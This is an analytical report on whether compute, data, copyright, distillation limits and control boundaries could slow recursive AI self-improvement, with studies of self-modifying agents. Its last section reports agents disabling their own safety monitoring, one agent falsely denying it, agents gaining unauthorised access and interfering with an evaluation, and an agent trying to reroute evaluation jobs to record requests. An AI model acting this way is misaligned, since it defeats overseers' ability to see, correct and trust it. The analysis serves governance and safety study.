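A more precise version of the compute objection relies on economists' estimates of σ for labour and physical capital in other industries, which mostly fall below 1. With equal weights and compute fixed at today's level, each such value sets a maximum speed for research, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Tom Davidson sets out these limits in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a parameter that converts to the elasticities below.

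| Elasticity | Maximum speed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI made this objection using an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that progress could reach at most about six times today's speed. Ideas would also get harder to find, so progress would slow again after reaching that maximum.

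Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that raising every colleague to the level of the best would speed up progress sixfold. Longer-run studies also find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have most of. This might take a factory years, but fast-thinking AI systems might do it in weeks.

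Davidson also finds a maximum speed below ten times today's implausible. With unlimited expert labour, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise all its software. He formed this intuition partly by talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

A more technical reply is that progress requires experiments, and compute matters only because it runs them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu's version with frontier experiments is designed to answer this objection. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs at a given level of capability, but they improve the largest models in the same proportion, so the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier stays the same.

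Davidson replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it did not.

He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion, and would matter only after research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. Even on this fairly aggressive view, limited compute probably prevents an explosion of that size, but perhaps too late to help people who want to control the early stages.

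### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's historical argument has a gap, because companies' final training runs kept growing even as they ran fewer near-frontier experiments. If methods discovered earlier became more valuable as models grew, progress could have continued without many large experiments, but it might still stop once training runs can no longer grow.

Some methods are much more useful on large models than on small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, and saw little benefit. On larger models, the memory reduction became crucial. A laboratory restricted to small experiments could have discarded the technique.

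It is uncertain how much past progress came from methods that work better at scale. A handful of them may account for much of the measured gain, and better data may account for even more. Epoch AI has warned that changing some assumptions behind estimates of algorithmic progress could shift those estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme model to show how measured algorithmic progress could mislead. Researchers usually assume that capability equals algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T, so doubling either one doubles capability. The model instead sets capability equal to T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If algorithms are already good enough for the current scale, A is at least as large as T, and capability equals T squared. An economist who divided capability by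 compute would then find "algorithmic progress" that rose exactly in step with compute. But if T were frozen, better algorithms would not raise capability at all.

The real world is less extreme. The same paper reports an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, has grown by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. This suggests that small experiments yield real improvements, but a company with fixed compute would find them more slowly than the historical record implies. A cap on compute would then be more effective than Davidson's preferred elasticity suggests.

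### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier elasticity estimates inconclusive and try to do without them. They ask how much better the next model becomes when the current one improves by a small amount. If the next model improves by at least as much, with no growth in human labour or compute, progress accelerates by itself.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. A 15% efficiency gain raises the index by roughly one point, so the loop sustains itself if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive.

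The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, as they reported in the survey about Mythos Preview, each point would have added about 9%. The authors consider the fourfold figure too high, so the actual figure may be below 9%. Research productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

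This was the position in September 2026, before METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest figure is probably higher. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff later reported a twelvefold gain in their own work, but they were using stronger models, and labour is only one part of research. The calculation suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining when coding agents were new, and that it may now be closer to that point.

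Limited compute could weaken the loop at two points. As AI labour outgrows the chips available for experiments, each further gain in capability contributes less to research. And if new methods help mainly in larger training runs, greater efficiency raises capability less. The paper also predicts "growth spurts". If a program already runs at half of its chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the program's speed, however quickly it finds the improvement.

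The number of chips can grow, because better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate and slower feedback loop. A cap on compute would break it even if the software loop continued.

### Chips and Anthropic's recent acceleration

METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but this leaves out research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once researchers could test many more ideas, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips for those tests.

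Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and the chips stay the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If the company also expands research compute tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. Measured in proportional growth, AI then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives AI about 44% of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is under half, which makes rules restricting research compute look more attractive.

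The calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded research compute in proportion to the gain in labour, which would make sense if each additional chip cost the company the same. In practice, more chips for research may mean fewer for paying customers, or a long wait for deliveries. If labour rose tenfold and research compute only doubled as a result, AI's share of the joint credit would be about 80%, or 64% of the total credit.

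Public data on spending do not settle this. Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and other infrastructure between July and September 2026, and Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the total had been growing fourfold annually. But that total includes chips for serving customers, and growth at a steady rate would have supported the old pace of progress as much as the new one.

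Anthropic's polls are also hard to reconcile with his argument. If research compute had kept up with a twelvefold rise in labour, his model would predict twelvefold progress in methods, but Cotra inferred only twofold to threefold progress. Either staff greatly overestimated their gains or compute did not keep up. The polls are weak evidence, and ideas becoming harder to find could explain some of the gap, but if compute did not keep up, AI would deserve more of the credit for the progress.

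Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. The extra chips were worth buying only because AI had produced more ideas to test, so METR could reasonably attribute their effect to AI. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful to someone deciding whether to withhold the chips. In his model, refusing the extra compute would have reduced the gain from tenfold to 3.5-fold, slowing the acceleration considerably without preventing it.

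METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Progress could still depend heavily on compute, since a company that can keep buying chips doesn't run into the limit.

### OpenAI's loss record

If methods are improving faster, the effect should be visible in pretraining. The standard measure of pretraining is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies often express it as perplexity. Loss depends on training compute and the quality of methods, and it does not saturate the way benchmarks do.

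*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist as a first step towards shared safety standards, gives the perplexity of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Each further multiplication of compute ordinarily produces a smaller fall in loss, so the steeper line needs an explanation.

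AI-driven research is one possible explanation, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane one. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Spud, a model from around March 2026, combined those two years of work, and OpenAI then used the accumulated chips for larger runs. The timing fits this account. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

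If gw is right, the steep stretch comes from a one-time backlog of human research and unused compute, and the line should flatten once OpenAI has used them up. If the line kept falling steeply with a similar amount of training compute, that would be much better evidence that AI had sped up the search for methods. A few months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Broader measures of OpenAI's progress do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that reward long reasoning.

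Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company that had to stop at a certain loss could use its chips for reinforcement learning instead, or use the time to look for better training methods.

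## Training data and feedback that people control

Besides chips, a training run needs text for the model to predict and problems for it to attempt. People outside the AI companies supply much of this material, and they could refuse to supply more.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A company short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A company short of quality needs better demonstrations of skills its data already include, and one short of coverage needs examples of something its data don't show, such as how to operate a machine in a factory. When people refuse to provide data, they do the most damage to coverage, because the company has no stored examples to use instead.

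### Who controls the data

| Data | Who could withhold it | When refusal would hurt | Value of copies already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text already collected | Authors, publishers, website owners | Slowly, as the collection ages | Useful for every later model |
| Records of customers' use | Customers, by contract or by leaving | Over the next model or two | Useful for familiar kinds of request |
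| Expert-written tasks and grading rules | Specialists and the firms that hire them | When the company wants to teach a new skill | Useful until models master the tasks |
| Results of real-world experiments | Laboratories, hospitals, factories | At once, for anything nobody has tried | None for future experiments |
| Model-generated data | The developer, or a competitor whose model it copies | Never for its own model, soon for a competitor's | Useful for later models |

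Owners of published text have little leverage. A newspaper that blocks AI companies today withholds its future articles, but the companies may already have its archive. Forethought adds that researchers can use the same data in every experiment, so a company can keep testing new methods without collecting more. Refusal would still hurt companies somewhat, because the limited supply of good text already reduces what they gain from larger pretraining runs.

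Expert-written tasks are harder to stockpile. Companies train models in reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings with a task and an automatic score. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how an engineer at the firm Mechanize spends a week building one environment to correct one failure in a leading model. Some of the necessary experts are rare. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. This takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are only so many of them to hire. McIntyre sells these environments, so he benefits if they seem hard to make, but his account fits the billions of dollars a year that the companies pay outside suppliers for data.

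In most fields, a single expert who refuses to provide training data or feedback is easy to replace. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build example financial models, and many other people can do that work. In a narrow specialty, a few dozen people refusing together could delay training in one skill for a while, but they could not take back the tasks they had already delivered.

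People who control future experiments have more power than people who control existing data. If a hospital refuses to run a drug trial, a model can't learn the result, however much medical text it has read. But an AI company runs its experiments on AI using its own chips, so the hospital's refusal would not affect the self-improvement loop.

### What release adds

Releasing a model gives its developer data that internal use cannot match, because people inside the company mostly use it for problems that come up in building AI. Customers bring tasks the developer would not have invented, and what they do with the answers shows whether they were good. For example, a programmer keeps or deletes the code, and an accountant corrects the formula.

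A company automating its own research can train its model on the problems that matter for self-improvement. Forethought points out that the company can watch where the model fails and build training tasks around the failure. Customers who withheld their records would therefore make the next model less useful in their own industries but do little to stop it from helping build its successor. Many business customers already withhold them. According to Forethought, AI companies win business contracts today by promising never to train on the customer's data.

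AI companies have huge amounts of code but few records of how a good researcher decides what to try next. Their employees could supply this data, for example by letting the company record their screens. Employees would find it harder to refuse than customers, who can buy from someone else.

### Whether a shortage of data would slow the loop

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that the data for most valuable skills do not exist yet. The internet has a lot of writing about negotiation, management and war, but few records of people doing these things step by step. Training a model on such writing is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception because a program's text is the work itself, and Reed thinks this is one reason models learned programming first.

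Reed argues that greater sample efficiency, the usual answer, doesn't help when there are no relevant examples, because it only lets AI learn the same skill from fewer of them. He also doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap. To simulate a task, a system has to know what success looks like, and for products and elections that depends on choices that customers and voters have not yet made. A model that improved in isolation would get better at its tests without getting much better at what the tests were supposed to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

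In that essay, Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research and denies only that superhuman ability in other fields would quickly follow. He went further in telling Transformer that the need for data would slow the intelligence explosion itself, because research depends on skills people learn through experience and rarely write down. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough recordings to start training, and the first attempt would fail.

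Forethought replies that AI systems good at research would look for a better way of learning instead of collecting examples of every job. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used the same learning method to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly. If an automated laboratory found a method as efficient as human learning, AI systems would need only as much experience as a person does. For each job, 1,000 people could provide about 300 years of experience by recording themselves at work for four months.

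Forethought expects a shortage of data to slow progress in two ways. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what experts already know, but once models surpass the experts, AI will have to create better examples from scratch. New methods will also arrive without the millions of tutorials and code samples that today's models learned the old ones from. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software explosion. In its example, the first stage would have taken four months and the second one month. If a lack of data makes each stage take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, so progress still accelerates.

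This conclusion depends on the delay being proportionally the same at each stage. If judging examples became much harder as models moved further beyond human ability, the second stage might also take six months, and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought cites the lack of human examples at both stages as a reason to expect the same proportional delay. That shows both stages would be harder, but not that they would be harder by the same factor.

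Forethought and Reed both think that trained models generalise poorly and that a model needs some real data from a field to become good at it. Forethought also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. They disagree about whether AI researchers inside a data centre, using mostly digital tasks, could find a far more efficient way of learning and could tell that they had found it. Forethought would develop the method on some tasks, test it on very different ones, such as a computer game or accounting software, and confirm it on a few real jobs. Reed doubts that tasks chosen in a laboratory can show which method would work best outside it.

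Experience partly supports both of them. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. But language models still learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, and Forethought admits that it is unclear how much their efficiency has improved. According to analyses Reed cites, most of the measured progress came from better data.

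Current models are also not very good at this kind of research. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) gave 13 leading models 45 AI research tasks, including choosing training data. Models started each task from a working baseline and were scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result they closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Perfection may be impossible on some tasks, and the benchmark comes from Scale AI, which sells training data. Still, a system that struggles to improve pretraining seems unlikely to replace it soon with something far more efficient.

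### Data that models write for themselves

If models could produce all the data their successors needed, nobody outside the company could withhold it. Model-generated data already works well when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems, attempt each one many times and keep only the solutions that pass a check. AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules of chess decide who has won. It mastered the game after four hours of playing itself.

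An unreliable check does the most harm on problems that models usually fail, which are the ones companies most want new data for. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, and an automatic grader accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader would accept the 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so five sixths of the new training data would be wrong. If the model solved half the problems, about 95% of the answers the same grader accepted would be correct.

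Reed notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real programs. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read or a bad fit for the project, and recognising this takes a person, or a model that has learned from people's decisions. Checking whether a research idea is promising is even harder, because it may take months to find out.

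Experts can also help by setting problems that no human could solve, as long as they can recognise a solution. Forethought sees this as evidence that data quality can keep rising beyond the human level. A model can also think for longer than usual and train its successor on the result. Both methods use compute. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often work less well than a mix that includes some human data.

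Checking results in the physical world is slow. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of exaggerated claims about AI. The cars improved through a loop similar to AlphaZero's, but it took decades because safety and practical problems limited the speed of each round.

### Copyright and licences

Data owners could stop a determined developer only if they controlled data that the developer needed and could not copy, buy elsewhere or generate. Published text rarely meets that test, so copyright mainly affects its price. In June 2025 two California judges ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that the companies' training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, though one of the judges said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained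 a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. That is a large sum for authors, but only about two weeks of the company's spending on chips and other infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A court order to destroy a whole training collection, or the models trained on it, would be far more serious. Even then, a rich company could license replacements or train in another country.

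Owners of private business data have a stronger position because no copy is available elsewhere. Reed thinks these owners have much more power than they realise and should use it, as Ukraine already does. Forethought expects most of them to make a deal eventually. An AI company could offer more than the owner's expected future profits, or train a model that only the owner may use.

Some owners might still hold out. Forethought imagines three firms in the sandwich industry that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, total profits rise to $9. If only two sell, the total is $5, but the third firm controls the one thing everyone needs and can take $4. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them instead of $2, so no pair wants to sell without the third. A deal among all three is also unstable, because at least one firm would get $3 or less and could do better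 by holding out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. Such a standoff could keep AI out of an industry for years, but it would hardly affect a developer whose immediate aim was better AI research.

### Copying another company's model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but the practice itself is not illegal, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) explains. It can also require little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Once they had the answers, they could reuse them without going back to OpenAI.

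Companies have found it hard to enforce their terms. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reported that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The developers spread their requests over many routes, including resellers called "transfer stations" that make the requests hard to trace. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct copying may be fairly easy to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent developers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

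Better enforcement seems to cause delays. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that new American limits on computing power could push the release into 2027. This is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Sources also disagree about how much copying matters. AsiaOne cites an American official who said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several, including better engineering.

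These limits work only against companies that are behind. The company with the best model has nobody better to copy, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't affect its own self-improvement loop. Enforcement might even make it easier for the leader to slow down, since competitors would take longer to catch up.

### Limiting what systems know and may do

Developers and governments could also restrict what an AI system knows. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines intelligence as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right, given fixed knowledge and compute. It defines knowledge as what a system can read with its initial access, and control as the actions the system is able and permitted to take. Even a brilliant system achieves little without relevant knowledge, and even perfect knowledge is of little use to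 a system that cannot act. Luuk therefore wants developers to leave dangerous material out of training data, keep critical knowledge in separate compartments, and require independent approval for sensitive actions.

In a simple model that supports the argument, a system picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses would work, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)*r*. When one hypothesis in ten would work, a system with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better system makes progress 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it can't exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1).

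Each test takes equally long for both systems. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. Making the systems wait for authorisation at ten points cut the better system's advantage in software from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting adds the same amount of time to both. If one system needs 10 days for a job and another needs 90, 30 days of waiting makes it 40 and 120, so the better system still finishes first, but its advantage falls from ninefold to threefold.

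The advantage is limited because of how the model defines intelligence. A real research system could also invent a faster test or combine earlier discoveries into something new. The model includes neither possibility, so it cannot show that Forethought is wrong about AI finding better ways to learn.

Knowledge boundaries are also poorly suited to AI self-improvement. Luuk accepts that they are weakest in purely digital work, where experiments are fast, and AI research is mostly digital. Today's models already know how to train other models, and every developer has the textbooks and code. A developer could withhold knowledge of how to make a pathogen from a successor model, but could hardly exclude machine learning and still use the model for AI research. Control boundaries, such as a rule that no model may start a training run without a person's approval, are more promising. But the developer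 would have to impose the rule on itself, and Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure tends to weaken approval requirements that cause delay.

Luuk prefers these boundaries to limits on intelligence for two reasons. First, if progress were very fast, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it were slow, the other boundaries would have time to work. The first reason doesn't rule out a limit that applies before a training run starts. Second, if one developer held its system back, a more capable system elsewhere could still set off the explosion. But a competitor could ignore limits on knowledge and control just as easily.

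## Self-improvement without a new approval

A rule requiring a person to approve any training run a model starts would miss the many improvements that need no training run. For example, an agent can rewrite its harness (the instructions, notes, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent) without changing the model's weights. With access to the weights and a few chips, it can also make small changes to the model itself. It would need a large cluster only to train a new frontier model.

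| Improvement | What changes | What it takes | Permission it usually runs under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better harness | Text and code around a fixed model | Use of the model and write access to the agent's files | Standing permission to use the model |
| Small weight update | Some weights, or a small add-on to them | Access to the weights and a few chips for hours or weeks | A team's share of a cluster |
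| New frontier model | All the weights | Tens of thousands of chips for months | Explicit approval by executives |

Harness changes need the least permission, but Chen and colleagues point out that they accumulate indefinitely, whereas a corrected answer disappears when the task ends.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the changes instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files.

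In each of 80 rounds, a program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The program then tested the new version on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if it could still edit code. It kept every version that could still edit code, including some that scored worse than their parents, because a weak version sometimes led to a strong one.

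The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were fairly ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving themselves.

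The best harness also worked with other models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%, though the score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose only from 23% to 33%. A company can therefore reuse an improvement in the harness with its next model.

Before the run, the researchers chose the model and the tests, wrote the first agent, and fixed the rules for choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. They also confined the agents to isolated environments with time limits and paid for the run, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000. After that, no one had to approve each of the 80 changes, although the researchers monitored them and kept a full record. The fixed model limited how good the agents could become. In principle, an agent could also rewrite its own training script, but Zhang and colleagues left this out because training takes so much compute.

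Later systems let agents change more. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the mechanism that produces new versions editable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system improve its evaluators. An AI reviewer stays fixed for a period while it grades the coding agents, and rival reviewers compete on code changes already labelled as accepted or rejected. If a rival scores higher, it replaces the reviewer, and the program discards the old grades.

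With GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort, this approach solved 82.1% of held-out coding tasks, compared with 75% when the evaluator stayed fixed. The model alone solved 68.8% at low effort and 83% at high effort, so the better harness improved the score about as much as letting the model think for longer. In another experiment, agents that wrote scientific papers raised their acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but a panel of AI reviewers judged the papers. People still supplied the labelled examples used to decide which reviewer was better.

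These gains are not reliable. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), models revised their own notes and tools while playing games such as chess and Go. Some improved steadily, others hardly at all, and the gains carried over only partly to harder opponents. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) tested short written lessons that small models might learn from their failures. On one benchmark, only two of 12 lessons passed a strict screen. On another, models scored higher with a neutral note than with either set of learned lessons, though most of the tasks had scoring defects. The paper also cites a comparison in which rewriting the harness did no better than using the same budget for repeated attempts.

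### A model that writes its own training data

Changing a model's weights can give it knowledge that it no longer has to look up. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system that does this with training data the model writes itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, a short factual passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. A program trained the model on this material, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The program tried five lists for each passage, kept the one that led to the best answers, and trained the model to write more lists like it.

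The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 39.7% after training on the passages and its own lists. After two rounds of learning to write better lists, it reached 47%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

The wording of the request mattered about as much. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways, it scored 49.4% without the extra training and 55.6% with it. A person's choice of one sentence had raised the score more than both rounds of self-improvement did under the original wording.

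SEAL also learned to choose training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it learned to choose. The model solved every puzzle when people designed the settings. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, chosen from ones they knew the model could solve with good settings.

SEAL gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. It also relied on people to supply the questions that tested whether an update had worked. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a "self-edit" could in principle be any program, including one that changes the model's harness. In practice, both SEAL and this follow-up study let the model choose only training data and settings, and people specified the procedure for applying them.

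*RSIGym* (2026) gives agents a closed environment in which to retrain models and rework harnesses. One agent expanded its training set from 45 examples to 1,691 without raising the score. It eventually found that training on its data format had taught the model not to reason. After it switched to 690 examples of the original model's own work, with the reasoning kept separate, the score rose from at most 0.056 to 0.101. The diagnosis was correct, but with a fixed training recipe the agent could do little more than reproduce what the original model already did. The open model Qwen3.8-27B also ran experiments to improve itself, but made no overall gain.

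### How many chips each run takes

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable round figure for the H100 chips that SEAL used. That is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Dividing the number of operations in a training run by this figure gives the chip-days it needs. The costs below assume a rent of $3 per chip-hour for illustration.

| Training operations | Chip-days | One way to do it | Cost |
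|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10^19 | 1 | 2 chips for 12 hours | $72 |
| 10^22 | 289 | 8 chips for 36 days | $21,000 |
| 10^24 | 28,900 | 289 chips for 100 days | $2.1 million |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 chips for 100 days | $208 million |

SEAL's experiment with passages belongs in the top row, since each of its two rounds took about six hours on two chips.

Nobody can carry out a training run of 10^26 operations quietly, because it depends on executives, engineers and power suppliers for more than three months. Other teams also lose the use of 29,000 chips and will want to know why. Any of these people could object, and some could stop the run.

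Eight chips fit in a single server. In a cluster of 29,000, 1% of the chips would finish a run of 10^22 operations in a day, and the whole cluster would finish it in under 15 minutes. Such a run would not stand out among the experiments that researchers and their agents launch every day. The cluster's software would probably record it, but a record is useful only if someone reads it or another program flags it.

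A run this small cannot produce a new frontier model, but it can change an existing one considerably. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 10^22 operations is enough to train a seven-billion-weight model on about 240 billion tokens. Ten thousand such runs would use as much compute as one run of 10^26 operations, but they would not add up to a frontier model if each update made the model forget part of what it had learned.

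Small runs also contribute indirectly to frontier models, because researchers use them to look for better methods. If an agent finds one overnight, the company can use it in the next large run. The executive who approves that run also approves using the method, although nobody specifically approved the experiment that led to it.

Zhang and colleagues could improve an agent built on Claude without seeing Claude's weights, because they only had to send requests to the model. To retrain a model as SEAL does, an outside developer needs the weights or an owner willing to retrain the model on request. But an agent working on an AI company's research cluster might have access to both the weights and the chips.

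### How standing permission stretches

An engineer might ask an agent to reduce failures on a team's coding tasks, and give it write access to its own files and the use of eight idle chips. On Monday the agent rewrites its instructions. On Tuesday it adds a tool that asks a second model to check its work. A week later, it retrains that second model on examples of its own successes.

Every step serves the stated goal and stays within the access the engineer granted, but the engineer may have been thinking only of changes like Monday's. No single step goes much further than the one before, so there is no obvious point for the agent to stop and ask, or for the engineer to look again. If the agent then disables a check because the check keeps reporting failures, the change satisfies only the wording of the goal.

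This can happen to safeguards too. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents later falsely denied doing so. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which five of its agents gained unauthorised access to the company's own research computers and interfered with an evaluation.

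Clearer instructions might have prevented the October cases, but they would probably have helped less in July, when the agents exceeded their access. Weakened monitoring is especially serious because standing permission is safe only if people can withdraw it, and they are unlikely to withdraw it if they cannot see how an agent is using it.

People can limit in advance what their permission covers. *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a model edit only declared parts of its harness. The system accepts an edit only if performance does not fall on the tasks the model learned from or on a separate set, and it records each edit so that people can reverse it. Performance still improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The paper acknowledges that higher-stakes changes would need a stricter test than the share of tasks passed. For example, an edit that removed a request for human confirmation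 might raise that share.

Technical limits are more reliable than instructions because they do not depend on how the agent interprets them. In one RSIGym run, an agent tried to direct an evaluation job to a server in its own workspace, where it could have recorded the requests, but the environment's network rules blocked the attempt.

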